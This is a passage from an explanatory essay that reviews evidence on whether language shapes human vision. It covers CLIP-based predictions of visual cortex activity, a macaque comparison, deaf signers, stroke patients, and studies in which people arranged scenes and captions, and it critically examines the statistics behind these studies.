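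The results with hidden pictures are harder to explain away than those with aliens or blues, because people had to detect that something was there. Even so, they may have used the word to decide which features to look for. Lupyan replied that attention and recognition are part of seeing, so an effect that works through them is still an effect on perception. The two sides disagree partly about where perception ends, and measuring more response times won't settle that.

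*Semantic Grounding of Novel Spoken Words in the Primary Visual Cortex* (2021) describes an experiment in which people heard new spoken words together with pictures of several members of one category, such as four different cats. Afterwards, brain scans showed that the words alone activated part of the left ventral visual cortex and the primary visual cortex, where visual processing in the cortex begins. But the people were listening to words at that point, not looking at pictures, so the result doesn't show that learning the words changed how cats looked to them.

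### Predicting the visual cortex from a network

Neural networks offer another approach, which doesn't depend on what people report. Researchers show the same pictures to a person in a scanner and to a network, then fit a weighted sum of the network's features f to the response of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue:

response(x) ≈ w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_d f_d(x)

Researchers fit the weights w on some pictures and test the predictions on others. If CLIP's features predict activity in the visual cortex better than those of a network trained without captions, one might conclude that the cortex also contains something that comes from language.

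Wang, Kay and colleagues found such an advantage in *Incorporating natural language into vision models improves prediction and understanding* (2022). They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans of people looking at photographs. CLIP explained up to 78% of the variance in a single voxel's response to new pictures. In higher visual areas, it explained more unique variance than either a network trained on ImageNet's labels or BERT, a language model. They suggested that captions capture what matters to people in a scene.

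CLIP had also trained on far more varied pictures than its rivals. A later paper, *Natural language supervision with a large and diverse dataset builds better models*, credits both language and the diversity of the data. When the group compared a CLIP-style model with an image-only model trained on the same 15 million images, the advantage shrank. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* that the remaining advantage was mainly in brain areas that respond to bodies and faces.

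Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, compared how well 224 models predicted brain activity. With other factors held constant, models trained to match images with captions did about as well as models trained on images alone. The choice of training images made the largest and most consistent difference. The researchers also warn that the method may be too flexible, because many models predicted brain activity well even though they represented images in clearly different ways. The weights fitted to predict brain activity can amplify a feature that the network itself hardly uses.

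Language statistics alone can also predict visual responses. Bonner and Epstein (2021), in *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics*, scanned people looking at single objects on meaningless backgrounds. They tried to predict the responses from two sets of embeddings, one based on which words occur together in about 100 billion words of text and the other on which objects occur together in 22,210 photographs. The text embeddings did best in areas that specialise in objects, and the photograph embeddings in an area that specialises in scenes. The object areas could match the text embeddings without any influence from language, because those embeddings group aeroplanes with cars and armchairs with stools, and a visual system could form much the same groups from shape and use.

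### Human judgements of pictures

CLIP models also predict people's decisions about pictures well. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) asked 91 people to work out which of two dinosaurs would like each of 120 pictured gifts. The hidden rule depended on whether the gift was metallic, a food or an animal, and no picture appeared twice. Another 82 people learned to choose the more rewarding of two pictures. Out of 86 networks, the seven that best predicted people's choices in the dinosaur task were all CLIP models, as were the top six in the reward task.

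Here the advantage remained when the models had the same architecture and trained on the same 15 million images. A CLIP model always predicted people's choices better than SimCLR, which learns to match altered copies of an image. A model trained with both models' losses did best. Demircan and colleagues caution that a caption may carry more information than an altered copy of the picture, so CLIP may have had more information to learn from.

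Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, used 4.7 million judgements in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures to estimate how similar people find 1,854 objects. They then used an algorithm to match the rows of this similarity table to those of a network's table, without telling it which rows stood for the same object. With the best CLIP model, the algorithm matched about 20% of the objects exactly, compared with about one in 1,854 by random guessing. With image-only models, it matched individual objects no better than chance, but it matched objects to the right broad category more often than chance.

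These results show that CLIP's vision resembles human judgement, which isn't the same as human vision. Someone picking the odd one out of a violin, a trumpet and a spade may well think "musical instrument", and a model trained on captions has an advantage in predicting that answer. Firestone and Scholl's objection about perception and judgement therefore applies to the comparison with models too.

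### The same test in monkeys

If a good prediction from a language model showed that language had shaped the visual cortex, the prediction should fail in an animal without language. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, call this test the "monkey razor". They used responses to the same 1,000 photographs from four people and six macaques. The human data came from fMRI and the macaque data from electrodes in the brain. Language models received only captions of the photographs, and the vision models received the photographs themselves. The table gives the average score for each kind of model, with higher numbers for better prediction:

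| Brain area | Image-only models | Language models | CLIP-style models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Macaque, high-level visual cortex | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Human, early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Macaque, early visual cortex (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

Language models predicted high-level visual cortex about as well in macaques as in humans. Models that did better on one species also tended to do better on the other. They did much worse in early visual cortex, which responds to things like edges, so having many features to fit doesn't fully explain their success in high-level cortex.

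To look for anything specific to humans, the researchers predicted the human responses from the macaque responses, the best image-only model and the best language model together. About 67% of the explained variance was common to the macaques and at least one model. The image-only model accounted for another 18.4%, and the language model for the remaining 14.6%. If language explained what makes human visual cortex different, the language model should have accounted for more.

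The monkey data don't rule out an effect of language on human vision. The specifically human variance that the language models explained was concentrated further forward and to the side, particularly in an area that responds to bodies, where Wang and colleagues' CLIP model also kept its advantage. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues suggest that this area may represent relations between people and objects in a way that is partly unique to humans. The macaques had also seen few natural scenes, and electrodes and fMRI record different things. But the test does show that a language model's good predictions aren't enough to infer a linguistic origin, because captions and photographs represent the same world, and a model trained on either can predict activity in a brain that learned only from sight.

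Two related findings help explain why such different models succeed. McMahon, Conwell and colleagues (2024), in *Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes*, report that the match between language models and the ventral visual cortex depends strongly on the nouns in the captions, so it mostly reflects which things are in the picture. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the features that best match the human brain are the ones shared by networks of very different design and training. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. The effect of captions is unlikely to show up in these dimensions.

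### Hearing people, deaf signers and stroke patients

Chen, Liu and colleagues accept that a better fit to CLIP can't by itself show that language affects the visual cortex, so they asked whether the fit depends on the brain's connections between visual and language areas.

They began with people without brain damage and three networks of the same design, ResNet-50. One was CLIP's image encoder, one had learned to classify ImageNet pictures, and the third, MoCo, had learned from images alone. For small spheres of tissue throughout the ventral visual cortex, they used representational similarity analysis to compare the brain's arrangement of the pictures with each network's. Because the networks' arrangements resemble one another, they calculated partial correlations, which remove what another network already explains. With one rival network, the formula is

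partial r = (r_CB − r_CM · r_MB) / √[(1 − r_CM²)(1 − r_MB²)]

where r_CB is the correlation between CLIP and the brain, r_MB between MoCo and the brain, and r_CM between the two networks. If these are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.50, CLIP keeps a partial correlation of about 0.15. If MoCo's correlation with the brain is 0.40 instead, CLIP's falls to zero. Chen and colleagues removed the contributions of both other networks from CLIP's fit.

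They did this for four sets of scans. The next table shows where CLIP had a significant fit of its own, and what happened when they replaced the networks with a CLIP and a SimCLR model that had both trained on the same 15 million images:

| Participants and pictures | Task | CLIP's own fit | With matched training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 hearing people, 95 objects | Name the object aloud | Left side | None |
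| 32 deaf signers, same objects | Name it in sign language | Left side | None |
| 33 hearing people, 14 grey fruits and vegetables | Say whether it is usually red | Left side | Right side |
| 3 hearing people, 720 objects | Spot artificial images | Both sides | Both sides |

The deaf signers' results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the hearing people, so the effect doesn't depend on speech or hearing. But the signers were fluent in Chinese Sign Language, so this comparison doesn't test vision without language. In the first three groups, the fit was clearly stronger in the left hemisphere, where the language network mostly lies. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect comes from language.

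Two of those groups named the pictures while in the scanner. Naming an object uses language whether or not language affects ordinary seeing, and it could send signals back to the visual cortex. Only the three people who watched for artificial images had a task that needed no words or knowledge about the objects, and none of them showed a stronger fit on the left. Chen and colleagues suggest that three people may be too few to reveal such a difference.

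The control with matched training data weakens these findings further. CLIP's advantage vanished in both naming groups, and no group showed a consistent preference for the left. Chen and colleagues point out that the matched CLIP performed poorly. It classified 40.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly by comparing them with category names, against 76.2% for the original CLIP. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of less training data from the effect of a weaker model. Still, one can't credit captions with an advantage that mostly disappears when an image-only model trains on the same pictures.

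### Damaged connections

The more original evidence comes from 33 stroke patients, whom Chen and colleagues scanned while they did the task with grey fruits and vegetables. The patients answered correctly 90% of the time, about the same as people without brain damage, who scored 92%. The strokes had largely spared the ventral visual cortex, but damage to the white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain areas, varied between patients.

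To measure it, the researchers used a scan that tracks the movement of water in tissue. Water moves more easily along intact fibres than across them, so a weaker preference for one direction suggests damage. They located the fibre bundles between the ventral visual cortex and six language areas in 35 healthy people, then measured the same bundles in each patient. For each bundle, they fitted a regression relating its condition to how well the three networks matched the patient's visual cortex, allowing for the total size of the damage:

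| Left language area at the far end | p-value of the regression | Weight for CLIP | Weight for MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular gyrus | 0.020 | 0.38 | −0.58 |
| Posterior middle temporal gyrus | 0.082 | 0.31 | −0.49 |
| Anterior temporal lobe | 0.154 | 0.31 | −0.47 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 0.303 | −0.03 | −0.27 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, orbital part | 0.303 | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| Middle frontal gyrus | 0.886 | −0.05 | −0.13 |

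Only the connection to the left angular gyrus, an area where the parietal lobe meets the temporal lobe, gave a significant result. The weaker this connection was, the less a patient's visual cortex resembled CLIP (r = 0.41) and the more it resembled MoCo (r = −0.51). Damage to the corresponding connection with the right angular gyrus made no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex normally combines visual input with linguistic experience, and reverts to a more purely visual organization when it is disconnected from language areas.

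The statistics are weaker than this conclusion needs. The researchers tested six connections without correcting for the number of tests. With six independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by six, which turns 0.020 into 0.12. The researchers also used one-tailed tests for the two correlations, which count only results in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. With two-tailed tests and a correction for six connections, the correlation with CLIP has a p-value of about 0.12 and the one with MoCo about 0.02. The patients' growing resemblance to an image-only network is therefore the better supported result. When the researchers used the visual cortex on both sides instead of the left alone, the correlation with CLIP rose to 0.47 and would just remain significant after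 the same corrections.

The table also gives little reason to single out the angular gyrus. The weights for the two temporal areas are almost as large, and finding a significant result for one connection but not another doesn't show that the two differ. A whole-brain search found much the same region, near the angular gyrus and the posterior middle temporal gyrus, but it used the same patients and measurements. The comparison with the right hemisphere is also less equal than it looks, because more patients had damage on the left, which makes an effect on the left easier to detect.

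With matched training data, the patients' result mostly held up. The correlation between the connection to the left angular gyrus and CLIP's fit was 0.34, with a p-value of 0.028 one-tailed, or about 0.06 two-tailed. The correlation for the right angular gyrus was 0.18, so the two sides differed little here. Oddly, the patients' correlation held up even though the advantage it was meant to explain nearly vanished in healthy people. Each patient's fit also rests on only 14 pictures (91 pairs), and on a task that requires knowing a colour the picture doesn't show.

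### Language or knowledge

*Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) almost certainly covers the same 33 patients, since the number, task and accuracy are identical. It examined how strongly the ventral visual cortex represents the typical colours of fruits and vegetables. After correction for multiple tests, this strength correlated with the connections to the left anterior temporal lobe and the posterior middle temporal gyrus, but not with the connection to the angular gyrus. The correlation was 0.56 for the left anterior temporal lobe and −0.01 for the right.

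Similarity to CLIP and knowledge of colours are different measures, so both studies can be right. Together they are fairly good evidence that damage to connections in the left hemisphere changes activity in the visual cortex, but weak evidence that any particular connection is responsible.

The evidence is weaker that the damage cuts off language in particular. Chen and colleagues describe the angular gyrus as a hub that combines meanings from language and from the senses, and the anterior temporal lobe is often described similarly. The researchers found their language areas by looking for tissue that responds more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Sentences have meaning as well as grammar, so this method also picks up areas that deal with meaning in general. A patient could lose the influence of what they know about tomatoes, much of it learned by eating and handling them, without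 losing any specifically verbal influence. Chen and colleagues answer that the right angular gyrus also combines the senses but had no effect, which helps their case only if general knowledge is spread evenly across the two sides of the brain.

Whatever the damage cuts off may not matter much for seeing, since the patients did the task as well as healthy people. In Liu and colleagues' data, how well patients knew the colours of things barely correlated with the strength of colour knowledge in the visual cortex (0.11), but it did correlate with the condition of the connection to the anterior temporal lobe (0.46). The patients mentioned earlier who had lost nearly all language could still tell who was doing what to whom in a drawing.

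The patients' results bear on when any influence occurs. If language shaped the visual cortex only during childhood, cutting the connection in adulthood should change nothing. Chen and colleagues propose two explanations for the results. Language areas may send signals to the visual cortex while a person looks at something, much as silent naming seems to help with the Russian blues, or the visual cortex may reorganise itself after the stroke. The strokes had happened between 3 months and 21 years earlier, which leaves time for reorganisation. In CLIP, captions affect the image encoder only during training, and the finished encoder receives no words. Even if Chen and colleagues are right, the human brain and CLIP would combine vision with language in different ways.

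### Arranging scenes and captions

Pictures and sentences could call up the same knowledge in people even if language doesn't change vision. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. In another session, at least a week apart, the same people arranged 100 captions of those photographs. The captions appeared as asterisks and showed their text only when the person pointed at them.

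When everyone's arrangements were averaged, the distances between pictures and the distances between their captions had a correlation of 0.781. Between individuals, the correlation was only 0.161. Averaging removes what is peculiar to each person, so the higher correlation describes what people have in common and leaves out much of any single arrangement. People also agreed with one another more about the pictures than about the captions.

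Both sets of judgements predicted the brain activity of eight other people who had looked at the photographs. The best correlations in the visual cortex were 0.363 for judgements of pictures and 0.353 for judgements of captions. Simkova and colleagues also analysed only each person's first session, when the people judging captions had not seen the photographs, and the caption judgements still predicted how other people's visual cortex grouped the photographs. The researchers found little brain activity that only the caption judgements or only the picture judgements predicted, and none of it survived correction for multiple tests.

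They then compared the judgements with two versions of a network from Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models*. The versions had the same design, training pictures and starting weights, but one had learned to name the categories in a scene and the other to predict a language model's embedding of its caption. The caption-trained version matched people's judgements better, for pictures as well as captions. It also did better than DINOv2, though DINOv2 differs from it in much more than its use of language.

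The experiment's design favours agreement. The 100 photographs were chosen so that their captions would differ as widely as possible, so most of the differences between them are easy to put into words. They show different kinds of things, such as people, animals, rooms and landscapes, rather than similar objects that differ in details like the exact curve of a handle. Some participants may also have imagined the scenes as they read, which would make their judgements of captions partly visual. Simkova and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that a language model with no access to pictures produced a similar arrangement.

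The agreement between people's judgments of pictures and of captions is a shared similarity structure, the weakest of the three senses of "language-like". People also need time and thought to decide how alike two scenes are, and they can use whatever they know about the scenes. Nothing in the results suggests that someone without language would group the photographs differently.

### Where the two maps meet

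The brain's maps of what people see and what they hear about seem to correspond but stay separate. In 2021, Popham and colleagues scanned the same people while they watched silent films and while they listened to stories, and worked out which categories, such as places or people, each spot on the brain's surface responded to in each case. The two maps lined up along the front border of the visual cortex. Where the cortex just behind the border responded to the sight of places, the cortex just in front of it tended to respond to stories about places, and the same was true of other categories.

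This coupling leaves vision and language in separate tissue, a little like CLIP's images and captions, which match while occupying different regions of their space. CLIP's images and captions match because training rewarded it, but the reason for the match in the brain is less clear. Signals from language could have organised the visual side. The visual side could equally have developed first and shaped the layout of the neighbouring tissue, so that tissue next to the areas that respond to places came to respond to words for places.

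Evidence from infants favours the second possibility, since their brain areas for faces and scenes are in place before they speak. Visual and language areas may still exchange signals once the visual maps are in place. In *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* (2025), nouns and verbs produced different activity in an area that normally handles visual motion. The researchers propose that the brain works out a word's meaning elsewhere, then sends information about the thing's movement back to one visual area and its shape to another. They think this helps sighted people predict what they are about to see.
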